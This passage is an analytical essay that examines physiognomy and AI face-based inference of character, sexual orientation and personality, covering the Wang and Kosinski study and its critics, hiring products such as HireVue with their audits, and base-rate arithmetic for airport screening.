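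Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, a German physicist and satirist, defined physiognomy in 1778 as the skill of identifying someone's mind and heart from the form of the body, chiefly the face, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". His definition covers judging character from the height of a forehead but not noticing a frown.

Lichtenberg was replying to Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss theologian who collected facial features and matched them to character. Lavater believed that people are handsome in proportion to their goodness and ugly in proportion to their badness. Lichtenberg pointed out that astronomers could predict an eclipse years ahead, but nobody could say whether the sun would shine in two days, because many more causes affect the weather, and that a human life is more complicated still. The same movement, repeated a thousand times, might line one person's skin and leave another's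 smooth. If a flat nose meant that a man enjoyed other people's misfortunes, Lichtenberg asked, would he start to enjoy them when someone pressed his nose flat?

This argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can read a particular person's character from their face. It also counts against the modern idea that years of smiling or scowling leave readable marks. But it doesn't prove that faces carry no information about character. Meteorologists can now forecast two days ahead quite well, and one cause among thousands can still produce a weak correlation.

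Nineteenth-century physiognomists added measurements. Little (2019) traces the theory of the "born criminal" to the early 1870s, when the Italian professor Cesare Lombroso examined the body of Giuseppe Villella, who had gone to prison for theft and arson. Lombroso came to believe that facial structure could identify born criminals. *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) recounts how the British statistician Francis Galton tried to find a criminal type by merging photographs of people charged with crimes, but failed. Psychologists still blend faces in much the same way to study personality.

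Governments used such ideas. Datta and colleagues recall that Nazi officials sorted people by skull dimensions, nose shape and eye color. The regime also sterilized more than 400,000 people against their will under laws modeled on American ones. People in power acted on claims about appearance that nobody had properly tested, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence for new ones, though this history can't show that a modern correlation is false.

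### The argument of Andrews, Smart and Birhane

In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), Andrews, Smart and Birhane criticize Kachur's study together with software meant to detect sexual orientation, criminality, autism and lying. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Software trained on labeled examples learns to reproduce the labels, and people made the labels.
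2. If the software is accurate on new examples, the data contain a real pattern, but accuracy doesn't show what causes it.
3. The studies don't establish construct validity, so their scores may not measure what they are named after.
4. Researchers who describe their methods as free of theory or human bias are hiding assumptions, which then escape criticism.
5. Anyone who acts on a score is treating one explanation of it as true, and acting on a wrong explanation harms people.

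They conclude that critics need to tackle the scientific and ethical failings of these systems together.

Labels do depend on human judgment, but this proves little by itself, because if it disqualified them, psychologists would have to give up questionnaires too. A criminal conviction depends on the police and the courts as well as on what someone did. A questionnaire answer also involves judgment, but the person giving it has watched their own behavior for years.

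A more serious problem is that accuracy doesn't establish cause. Andrews and colleagues don't deny that the programs are accurate on examples outside the training data. They argue that some of the patterns come from the world and others from the way researchers collected the data, and that a high score doesn't distinguish the two. They cite Wu and Zhang, who in 2016 trained software on fewer than 2,000 ID photographs of Chinese men and reported that it identified convicted criminals with about 90% accuracy. In the few pictures that Wu and Zhang printed, the criminals wore black T-shirts and looked older and gloomier, while the other men smiled and wore white collars and jackets.

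Kachur's group handled construct validity better than the argument implies, because they published the correlations needed to check it. But those correlations are evidence against the validity of the scores, which did not separate the five traits well.

Researchers in this field have long claimed to work without theory. Galton recommended gathering facts without any theory that might prejudice the observer. Karl Pearson, a pioneer of eugenics, thought that speculating about the causes of heredity would only damage the science. Wu and Zhang likewise described their software as free of the biases of human observers. But every such study involves choices about whom to photograph, what to ask them, and which differences between pictures count as differences between faces, and calling the method objective makes those choices harder to notice.

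A wrong explanation can cause harm. Andrews and colleagues describe a hospital program that mistakes a woman's heart attack for anxiety, because most of the research behind it was on men, and sends her home untreated. But people can sometimes act on a forecast without believing any explanation of it, as an insurer does when it charges more in some postcodes. An employer who rejects someone for "low conscientiousness", however, is relying on an explanation, and it is wrong if the score doesn't measure conscientiousness.

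Accurate software can also do harm. According to Datta and colleagues, 66 countries criminalize same-sex activity, and in those countries an accurate detector of sexual orientation could be more dangerous to gay people than an inaccurate one. So better science would not always remove the moral objection.

### Two other versions of the charge

In their 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov discussed software that supposedly detects criminality from faces. They argued that engineers can easily train a program to do a task well without knowing what the task measures. They also warned that software can "launder" prejudice by making it look like an objective result.

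Their point about prejudice applies to the First Impressions dataset. A network trained on its labels will tend to rate African-American speakers below white speakers, and those ratings will look like objective measurements.

Stark and Hutson apply the charge of physiognomy more broadly. They define "physiognomic AI" as the use of software to infer or rank people's bodies, perceived character, abilities, future or protected characteristics (such as race) from their physical or behavioral characteristics. They regard even a program that finds faces in a picture as crudely physiognomic, because it applies a standard for what counts as a face. They expect critics to accuse them of lumping harmless technologies together with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles. They also cite the historian Sharrona Pearl, who found that physiognomy in nineteenth-century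 Britain extended to clothing and gesture.

The broad definition suits their purpose of persuading lawmakers to restrict a whole class of systems, but it is less useful for weighing evidence. It seems to cover software that uses a worker's attendance record to predict that they will be late next week, which is an ordinary and often correct inference.

Stark and Hutson also say that character cannot be reliably judged from external characteristics, so more data would not help. This has not been shown, although no one has reliably judged character from faces so far. Stark and Hutson also say that many products on sale predict no better than random number generators. That may be true of some, but Kachur's network did better than guessing.

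The charge of physiognomy is more convincing against the claim that software could make decisions fairer by replacing biased humans. Phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull, also believed their methods would make criminal justice fairer. An employer who is told that software would be fairer should ask for evidence that it is less biased than the employer's own interviewers, since general-purpose models can rely on facial stereotypes more consistently than people do.

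### The dispute over sexual orientation

The best-known argument about modern face reading concerns sexual orientation. In September 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study in which software distinguished gay people from straight people in photographs from a dating site. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017), the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had already accepted the paper, but its editors reviewed it again after a public outcry. The journal published it in 2018.

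Wang and Kosinski used about 35,000 photographs of white Americans. A face-recognition network converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. When given one gay and one straight person, the model rated the gay person as more likely to be gay in 81% of male pairs and 71% of female pairs. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%.

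They argued that much of this information lies in fixed facial features. Gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than straight women's. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. Andrews and colleagues report that the first version of the paper described the results as "strong support" for the theory, while the published version described them only as consistent with it.

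Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov offered simpler explanations for Wang and Kosinski's results, based on how people present themselves. In the study's composite images, the typical gay faces wore glasses and the typical straight woman wore eyeshadow. The critics surveyed 8,000 Americans and found similar differences in how people said they presented themselves. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions distinguished gay from straight women in 70% of pairs, almost the same rate as the software achieved from one photograph. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* reports the critics' conclusion that the study's privacy concerns had less to do with AI than with mass surveillance.

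The critics also thought that camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A picture taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose and forehead, while one taken from above does the opposite. Wang and Kosinski had found narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads in gay men, which would also result if gay men more often held the camera high.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from other dating sites, without restricting race or country. The table shows the percentage of pairs that humans or software ordered correctly from one photograph of each person.

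| Who or what judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, on Wang and Kosinski's photographs | 61% | 54% |
| Software, on Wang and Kosinski's photographs | 81% | 71% |
| Software, on Leuner's photographs | 68% | 77% |
| Software given only the positions of facial features (Leuner) | 62% | 72% |
| Software given only 25 colored squares (Leuner) | 63% | 72% |

For the last row, Leuner blurred each face into a five-by-five grid of colored squares, which removes nearly all detail of its shape. The software did as well with the squares as with the positions of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Skin tone, makeup, lighting and background could all affect the squares' colors.

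Leuner's results don't fully support the critics either. Given one gay and one straight man, the software still correctly identified the gay man 67% of the time when equal numbers of gay and straight men had beards, and again when equal numbers wore glasses. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation, with correlations of at most 0.16, but Leuner measured each angle separately, so a combination of angles could matter more.

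The source of the photographs is another possible confound. Leuner took all the straight people's photographs from one general dating site, but about nine in ten of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two sites for gay people only. The software may therefore have partly learned to recognize the website, for example from how it compresses pictures or the kind of portrait its users prefer.

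### How Wang and Kosinski replied

In an author note on *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang cite Leuner's thesis and a 2022 paper as successful replications. They reply that their software also worked on Facebook photographs, and that the outline of the face alone distinguished more than 70% of male pairs and more than 60% of female pairs. They also say that their network had learned to recognize the same person in different pictures, which made it focus on features hard to change.

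These points make it unlikely that the result was an artifact of one website, but they don't show that face shape caused it. A network that recognizes people can also use glasses or a beard that someone wears in every picture, and the outline of a face changes with the camera angle. In Leuner's photographs, the outline was among the least useful parts of the face, although it had been one of the most useful in the original study.

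Kosinski and Wang now say that the study isn't about the origins of sexual orientation, but they wrote in the paper that its findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". In the note, they also treat agreement with the hormone theory as perhaps the most important evidence that the software used real facial differences. This agreement is weak evidence if a higher camera would produce similar differences.

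Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, accept the classification results but object to the conclusions drawn from them. One reason is that about half the people in the study were gay. Suppose a program classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people correctly, and 40 people in a town of 1,000 are gay. It will flag 36 gay people and 96 straight people as gay, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged will be straight.

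Kosinski and Wang answer that a user could look only at the highest scores. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men were gay, as were nine of the top ten. Both calculations are sound, but neither is reassuring to gay people in a country that punishes homosexuality, because a government that persecutes them may not care much about wrongly accusing others.

Gelman and colleagues also point out that people on a dating site want others to know their orientation, so their pictures may be full of deliberate signals that a passport photograph would lack. The psychologist Alexander Todorov, who co-wrote *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, gives evidence for this in *Scientific American*. In an early study, people guessed men's sexual orientation correctly about 58% of the time from pictures on dating sites, but only 52% of the time from pictures that the men's friends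 had posted.

### How well the defenses work for personality

The simplest defense of personality scoring is that some correlations, including Kachur's, hold for people who were not in the training data. A later experiment on political views suggests that some such correlations remain even with careful controls. Kosinski and two colleagues asked students to pose with neutral expressions, controlled for grooming, and still found a correlation of 0.22 between software predictions and political orientation. Andrews and colleagues suspect that slight differences in how the students tilted their heads contributed to this correlation, and recommend a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

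They add that even a bite bar would not make it safe to infer a biological cause. This objection is fair if researchers claim that genes or hormones link the face to the trait, because photographs alone can't establish such a link. But it is too strict for the more modest claim that photographs carry some information about questionnaire answers, for which Kachur's group has reasonable evidence.

In their defense, Kachur and colleagues also admitted that they could not separate fixed facial features from makeup and head angle. That makes the study more honest, but it also weakens their claim that the results indicate "a potential biological basis" for the link.

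For these reasons, "pseudoscience" seems too harsh for the experiment itself. The researchers tested their network on new people and let others check the scores. "Weak evidence with an overstated conclusion" would be a better description. "Pseudoscience" is easier to justify for anyone who sells such scores as a reliable measure of someone's character.

Kosinski and Wang also defend their work as a warning. They say that companies and governments were already using facial recognition, and that they themselves had added no new tool. They also say that Facebook stopped showing users' "Likes" to the public by default within weeks of a 2013 paper in which Kosinski showed how much Likes reveal. Todorov replies that claims like theirs could encourage repressive governments to try the technology, and Andrews and colleagues say that companies have already treated such research as an opportunity.

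A warning may well need a demonstration, since people tend to ignore dangers that sound hypothetical. Kosinski and Wang are right that the threat to privacy remains even if the software relies entirely on grooming. But the warning required only a test of whether the software worked, so it can't justify the speculation about hormones. Kachur's group can't use this defense, since they suggested commercial uses for their method instead of warning against it.

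### Which work the charge fits

The charge fits best when researchers claim, as Lavater did, that the fixed form of a face reveals character. Nobody has yet produced the evidence this claim needs for the Big Five. Kachur's study comes close to making the claim because it offers biological explanations. The Photo Big 5 study has the same problem because it uses the same network.

The charge of physiognomy doesn't fit software that scores behavior on video, as Hickman's did. Lichtenberg excluded passing expressions from physiognomy, and what someone says in an interview isn't part of their appearance. People reasonably draw conclusions about each other from both. Hickman's scores are instead open to an objection about construct validity, because they barely matched people's own questionnaire answers. Software that analyzes the whole image is harder to classify, since it can respond to skin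 tone or face shape as well as to behavior, and its developers would have to show which it uses.

Predicting strangers' impressions isn't physiognomy either, as long as developers describe the result as an impression. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which describes a system called GlanceFace, says that the system's scores reflect how people come across, not their intrinsic personality, and that nobody should use them for high-stakes decisions. Impressions are worth studying because they affect people's lives even when they are wrong. In an article for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Todorov notes that chief executives who look competent tend to earn more without being better at the job, and that borrowers who look trustworthy get cheaper loans.

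Stark and Hutson would still object, since their definition includes "perceived character". Their worry is reasonable once the scores are used outside the laboratory. A recruiter who sees "conscientiousness: 0.42", and isn't told that the software was trained to reproduce strangers' guesses, will probably take it as a fact about the applicant.

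## Use in hiring: products, complaints and ethical objections

Companies have sold employers personality scores based on very different kinds of data, and some of their products did not use a picture of the candidate at all. This table covers the products that outsiders have examined most closely. DiSC is a scheme that scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness.

| Product | What the software received | What the employer got |
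|---|---|---|
| HireVue interviews, older models | Words, voice and, in some models, facial movements | Scores for qualities such as composure |
| HireVue interviews, models built since 2020 | Words and some features of the voice | Scores for qualities such as composure |
| Portrait, a HireVue game | Choices between pairs of pictures | Big Five |
| Retorio, as of 2021 | Video, including the background, and sound | Big Five |
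| Humantic AI | Text of résumés, LinkedIn profiles and tweets | Big Five and DiSC |
| Crystal | Text of résumés and LinkedIn profiles | DiSC |

### How HireVue dropped the face

HireVue, a Utah company, sells asynchronous video interviews, mostly to employers with many applicants, and software that can score the answers. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported in February 2021 that HireVue had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers. Customers most often used the software to screen applicants automatically at the start of hiring.

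In a 2019 statement that Guenzel and colleagues quote in their slides, HireVue claimed its scores gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence, communication skills, personality traits and overall aptitude for a job. It also said that 10% to 30% of a candidate's score came from facial expressions and the rest from language.

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. The main charges in its complaint, *In re HireVue*, are deception and unfairness.

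EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) called HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition deceptive, because the Federal Trade Commission's definition of the term includes software that analyzes a face to predict expression or emotion. HireVue apparently meant that it did not identify people by their faces, since the denial quoted in the complaint includes the phrase "identity recognition purposes". Settling this dispute over terminology would not show an employer whether the scores were any good.

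The unfairness charge was more substantial. EPIC said that candidates could not see their scores, find out how the software had produced them, opt out or challenge the result. It also said that HireVue had not ensured that its scores were accurate, reliable or valid. The complaint called the results "biased, unprovable, and not replicable", according to National Law Review. EPIC argued plausibly that models built on an employer's current top performers can repeat past hiring biases, but it had no measurements of HireVue's own errors. MIT Technology Review noted that outsiders could hardly have obtained such measurements, because most companies in this business won't release their data or explain their algorithms.

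On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments early in 2020. It said software had become so much better at analyzing language that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, added in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did.

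This is compatible with the earlier claim that facial expressions supplied up to 30% of a score. If people who give enthusiastic answers also smile more, a model can base part of the score on smiles and part on words, yet predict just as well from the words alone. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's words and facial expressions often "align closely", although smiling did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs.

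HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave SHRM another reason: the visual part contributed so little that it "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came a year after its complaint. Public pressure and the research findings probably both mattered. The research was HireVue's own, but the finding is more believable because the company had advertised facial analysis and had little commercial reason to conclude that it did not help much.

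Removing facial analysis took longer than the announcement suggests. A month earlier, ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) recorded that HireVue was still removing visual features from older models as each came up for annual review. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still used intonation. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors and HireVue was checking them for bias.

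### Face scoring still on sale in 2026

Other vendors still advertise what HireVue gave up. Zappyhire's *The New Way of Hiring* (July 2026) promotes automated video interviews that identify which of the Big Five traits candidates "fall into". Its banner advertises "facial biometric insights", and its text mentions speech, words and tone. The Big Five are scales rather than types, so it is wrong to describe candidates as falling into one trait or another.

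Gartner's buyers' guide to 27 products, *Video Interviewing Software Reviews and Ratings*, says that some advanced software can analyze candidates' facial expressions, nonverbal behavior and intonation to help decide whether they suit the employer. In their 2025 paper, Guenzel and colleagues cite Elevatus, which has advertised video interviews as a way to gauge personality. In the 2026 version, they write of the "growing use" of face-based scores in industry screening.

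Other listings don't specify what the software analyzes, so buyers have to ask. Talent Select AI promises a personality profile from every interview and bases its measures partly on the Big Five, according to *Talent Select AI*, an entry in SHRM's vendor directory. Big Five scores based on transcripts need different supporting evidence from scores based on faces, even if they look identical on a recruiter's screen.

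These descriptions are not evidence of validity, because they cover only what the software analyzes or is promised to do. Guenzel and colleagues call the algorithms that firms use to evaluate personality "largely proprietary and opaque". The best public evidence therefore comes from academic studies of other systems, such as Kachur's network and Hickman's interview models, and neither system's results support decisions about individual applicants. In *AI-Augmented Recruitment Interviews*, Jaworski, Makowski and Pondel (2026) studied whether real-time facial analysis could support decisions in interview-like conditions. They call this a feasibility study, and software can run smoothly during an interview without measuring anything relevant to the job.

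### What outside audits tested

HireVue hired outside auditors, and people have often cited their reports as evidence that its product works. HireVue (2020) published a summary of an audit by Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist. According to Landers, HireVue's Big Five scores came from Portrait, a game in which candidates say which of two pictures is more like them, and not from interviews. The interview software learned from trained evaluators' ratings to score other qualities, such as composure and dependability.

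The interview scores were fairly consistent. When the same people were assessed twice, on average 37 days apart, the two scores correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.50 for Hickman's rater-trained models after 16 days. Portrait's scores also agreed well with a standard questionnaire, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.75, except that its emotional stability scores correlated more strongly with the questionnaire's extraversion scale than with its emotional stability scale.

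HireVue also reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its scores and outcomes such as job performance and turnover, from 20 studies of 83,569 people. That is almost twice the correlation of 0.25 that Mõttus gives between conscientiousness and job performance. Landers accepted most of HireVue's claims but found that the company had barely described these outcomes. He also noted that sales rose at a cosmetics retailer after it adopted the product, but nobody had ruled out other causes, such as a stronger economy. His conclusions depend on the accuracy of the documents and answers that HireVue supplied.

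ORCAA, a consultancy led by the writer Cathy O'Neil, examined only one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA looked at whether the software gave the same scores as trained reviewers would have, and whether it treated groups fairly. It did not test whether high scorers did better at work, and it accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the promised fixes.

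In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal without the vendors' cooperation. They bought subscriptions for about $3,000 and submitted material from 94 graduate students. Both products analyze text, so the audit doesn't provide evidence about reading personality from faces. It tested stability, meaning whether the same person gets nearly the same score when something irrelevant changes.

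Crystal gave noticeably different scores to the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the trait. Its scores for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, calculated on the same day, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.53. Humantic AI's scores barely changed with file format, with correlations above 0.98, but adding a LinkedIn address to a résumé could change them almost completely. For extraversion, scores with and without the address correlated at 0.08. When the address was included, the software seemed to score the LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé.

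It also linked any email address in the document to that profile. The researchers could then change the score for a LinkedIn profile by submitting a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI had advertised 80% to 100% accuracy, and Crystal 80%.

Rhea and colleagues used a common rule that a test used to make decisions about individuals needs a reliability of at least 0.90. Kachur's network would fall short of that standard if it scored a single picture, because its scores for two pictures of the same person correlate at about 0.79 to 0.88.

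None of these audits tested whether a face reveals personality. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting came closer by changing the background behind Retorio's candidates, though they tested only a few people. An auditor could use the same method on a larger scale with a few hundred volunteers, several cameras and a subscription to the software.

### Objections that depend on inaccuracy

Some objections to screening by face would disappear if the scores were accurate. The most obvious is that employers using inaccurate scores would reject people more or less arbitrarily.

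Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the employer wants to interview the 200 most conscientious. It uses photo scores that correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.24, the average that Kachur's group reported. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the 200 people it invites would divide up roughly like this:

| Questionnaire score for conscientiousness | Invited by lottery | Invited by photo score |
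|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Middle three-fifths | 120 | 117 |
| Bottom fifth | 40 | 23 |

The employer does better than it would by choosing at random, but it rejects 140 of the 200 applicants who describe themselves as most conscientious and interviews 23 from the bottom fifth.

The advantage shrinks further if the employer wants good job performance rather than conscientiousness itself. Conscientiousness correlates with performance at about 0.25, so if that is the only link between the photo and the work, photo scores correlate with performance at 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. The software would then invite about 45 of the 200 applicants who would perform best, compared with 40 in a lottery. The photo might predict performance in some other way, as smiling apparently did in some of HireVue's customer-facing jobs, but a vendor would have to show that for each kind of job.

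Chandler (2026), who writes about corporate responsibility, quotes a similar objection from a column in *The Economist*: "aggregate patterns do not tell you how an individual will perform". Guenzel and colleagues reply that the same is true of other information employers use, such as the rank of someone's business school, which also explains little of the variation in pay but which recruiters still consider. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands near-certainty from face scores alone, but it doesn't help much when the employer has a better source of the same information, such as a short questionnaire that measures self-reported conscientiousness directly.

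Errors may also affect some groups more than others. SHRM describes research in which facial analysis worked better for men and lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned women. Merve Hickok, a former human resources executive who writes on AI ethics, told SHRM that facial expressions vary with culture, context and disability. MIT Technology Review reported experts' concern that people with disabilities and non-native English speakers would get lower scores.

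According to ORCAA, HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score. These included very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue closed the gap by having the software score short answers too. HireVue had also compared native with non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

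HireVue checked mainly whether different groups passed at similar rates, which doesn't show whether the software is equally accurate for them. Suppose scores correlate with conscientiousness at 0.24 for one group and not at all for another, perhaps because the software misreads their accents or expressions. If the employer invites a fifth of each group, the pass rates are identical. But 30% of the most conscientious fifth of the first group get an interview, compared with 20% of the most conscientious fifth of the second, the same as if candidates were picked at random. HireVue (2023) later hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms for race and gender bias. An audit would have to compare errors as well as pass rates to find this problem.

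Inaccuracy also makes it more serious that candidates can't contest a score. Someone who fails a typing test can ask to retake it, but someone whose face gets a low conscientiousness score may never find out, and it's unclear what they could offer in reply if they did. Parker told SHRM that HireVue could publish its algorithms but that it wouldn't help, because there were thousands of customized models. That may be true of the code, but candidates need to know what the employer concluded about them, and from what, so that they can produce a reference or past work that shows otherwise.

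### Objections that remain if the scores are accurate

In a discussion published by Chicago Booth, Alexander Todorov called it "ethically problematic" to infer traits such as competence and extraversion from faces when those inferences can decide who gets a job. Part of this concern would remain even if the inferences were accurate.

Guenzel and colleagues give a case that separates face-based personality screening from ordinary discrimination. They point out that a developer can program screening software to select people of every race and gender at equal rates. They then ask whether, among white male applicants, it is ethical to screen out those whose faces predict a less desirable personality. A check on pass rates by race and gender would find nothing wrong, yet a man could lose the job because of the shape of his jaw. Guenzel and colleagues say that this "violates autonomy and respect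 for individuality". In their slides, they ask the same question about people whose faces predict greater agreeableness, since an employer might want fewer kind people.

An employer could reply that it already tests other things people can't change much, such as how quickly they solve puzzles, and that personality itself is partly inherited. But a puzzle test lets applicants show the ability the employer wants, while a prediction from a face relies on the traits that similar-looking people have tended to have, not on anything the applicant has done. People disagree mainly about whether this difference matters morally. Someone who cares only about hiring the best workers will want the most accurate prediction available, but someone who thinks applicants deserve to be judged on what they have done will object however accurate the prediction is.

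This objection applies to software that responds to bone structure. It is much weaker against software that scores smiles or gestures, because people can change those. Candidates would then have a reason to practice the expressions that score well, as critics quoted by MIT Technology Review feared.

Consent is another problem, because an applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse. EPIC argued that candidates also can't consent to something they don't understand, and the algorithms were secret. ORCAA raised the question of who drops out, and HireVue's records suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment. The company planned to tell candidates to contact the employer's diversity team about alternatives. That is better than nothing, but a candidate might reasonably worry that asking for an exception would count against them.

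Software can score a photo without the applicant's cooperation. Guenzel and colleagues present this as an advantage for research, because the method works for anyone with a public picture. But an employer could also score an applicant's LinkedIn photo before deciding whether to reply. Opting out may not protect applicants. Rhea and colleagues entered participants' details in Humantic AI's opt-out form, but the old scores stayed on the dashboard and the software kept producing new ones.

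Guenzel and colleagues also worry that face scores give people less reason to improve. Suppose Omar used to miss deadlines but has spent two years learning to plan his work. A former manager could confirm the change, and Omar could report it truthfully on a questionnaire, but his face would look much the same. If employers relied on face scores, he would gain less from the effort. Knowledge at Wharton also reports the team's concern.

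This last objection depends partly on accuracy, although people often present it as a separate issue. To stay accurate after Omar changed, his score would have to change too. The complaint is about a score that is right about most people but out of date for those who have worked hardest to change.

### The case for using software

Employers who stop using face scores will usually rely on human judges, who have prejudices of their own. *AI-Driven Judgments* (Ma, 2025) summarizes research showing that attractiveness affects how people evaluate others at work, and that looking trustworthy or competent can also sway them, depending on the occupation. A recruiter in an unstructured interview also sees the candidate's face, and nobody records how much it influenced the decision.

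Software can at least treat everyone the same way. Parker told SHRM that some customers interviewed thousands of people a day, and that no company could conduct and evaluate so many interviews consistently by hand. ORCAA argued that HireVue's assessments were easier to audit than most hiring because there were written models and procedures to check. Rhea and colleagues' work supports this, since they could submit the same résumé twice and compare the results, which nobody can do with an interviewer, who would remember the candidate.

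But most of this supports asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers the same way, which an employer can do without analysing faces. HireVue kept the standard questions and automated scoring after it dropped visual analysis. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, one of Rhea's co-authors, welcomed HireVue's decision but told SHRM that going back to screening applications by hand "would be ludicrous".

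The other main defense is that a face is harder to fake than a questionnaire. Guenzel and colleagues found that a search for "Pymetrics walkthrough" brought up detailed advice on how to seem to have a desirable personality in behavioral tests that large employers use. They accept, though, that people might edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery if employers started scoring the pictures.

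Faking would have to be very common for a photo to be a better measure than a questionnaire. Photo scores correlate with honest questionnaire answers at about 0.24, so the questionnaire would be worse only if job applicants' answers correlated with their honest answers at less than that. Faking lowers this correlation when some applicants exaggerate much more than others. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, their order wouldn't change and the correlation would stay at 1.

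### Evidence that would change the argument

A vendor that wants to defend face scoring should withhold the software's scores from everyone until the new employees have worked for a year, then compare the scores with their performance. Managers who see the scores earlier may treat high scorers better. The vendor should also show, for each kind of job, how much facial data improves predictions based on a transcript and a questionnaire, since HireVue found that it usually added little. It should publish the software's errors by race, disability and accent, and rescore the same candidates on another day with another camera.

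Critics who rely on inaccuracy have to show that face scores do worse than the method that would replace them. In the fairest test, recruiters and software would judge the same applicants, and the employer would then follow everyone who was hired. The employer could also hire a few applicants at random, so that the results would not cover only people whom one side preferred. If the software made fewer errors than the recruiters for every group, the objection about arbitrary rejection would be much weaker.

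Such results would not settle whether it is wrong to reject an applicant for the shape of his jaw, but evidence can help with some other ethical questions. Researchers could offer applicants a real alternative to the face score, such as a questionnaire, and count how many take it. If most people switch when refusing carries no penalty, those who accept the score under ordinary conditions are probably not consenting freely. HireVue planned a survey on whether some groups are less willing to take automated assessments. That would be a start, though people may answer differently when no job is at stake.

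## Surveillance, and what the law forbids

A job applicant who records a video interview knows that someone will judge it, but a person walking past a camera doesn't know that software is scoring their face, so they can't refuse, ask for the result or offer evidence against it. A security agency is also usually looking for a handful of people in a large crowd, whereas a recruiter might be looking for the most conscientious fifth of applicants.

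### Ten people among 100,000

Suppose 100,000 passengers pass through an airport in a day, and ten of them are planning an attack. No study has shown that personality scores can identify such people. Kachur's photograph network ranks two randomly chosen people correctly on a trait 58% of the time. Assume, generously, that a face score separates attackers from other passengers equally well, so that an attacker scores higher than another passenger 58% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average attacker scores about 0.29 standard deviations above the other passengers' average.

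The airport chooses a cutoff and stops everyone who scores above it. The table shows the expected results for this system and two much better ones.

| System | Attackers stopped, out of 10 | Innocent people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Weak score, top 1% stopped | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Weak score, top 10% stopped | 1.6 | 10,000 |
| Weak score, cutoff low enough to catch eight attackers | 8 | 71,000 |
| 80% of each group classified correctly | 8 | 20,000 |
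| 99% of each group classified correctly | 9.9 | 1,000 |

If guards stop only the top 1% of passengers, they question about 1,000 innocent people a day and miss all ten attackers on roughly four days out of five. To catch eight of the ten, they have to stop 71% of passengers.

If software correctly classifies 80% of attackers and 80% of everyone else, then in a crowd of 100,000 people that includes ten attackers, it will flag eight attackers and almost 20,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in 2,500 will be correct. Faception, an Israeli start-up, claimed 80% accuracy for its software in 2016. Popular Science took this to mean that one in five people whom the software classified as terrorists or pedophiles would be innocent. If the software were equally accurate for both groups, that would be true only if half the people scanned were terrorists or pedophiles.

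The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of attackers in the crowd, s is the share of attackers whom the software flags, and f is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Here p is 0.0001. Even if the software caught all ten attackers, it could flag only one innocent person in 10,000 if half of its alarms were to be correct.

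Using an alarm to prompt a closer look, not an arrest, is reasonable if the look is quick, but guards would still have to check 20,000 people to find eight. Scanning people again wouldn't help much. Many tests become more accurate with repetition because their errors partly cancel out, but a person's face changes little from day to day, so an innocent passenger who set off the alarm once would set it off at every airport that used the software.

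*Hide your face?* (2016), a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, makes the related moral point that a person's face stays the same whether or not they have committed a crime. Someone could therefore do nothing wrong for a lifetime and never improve their score.

### What Faception claimed and who bought it

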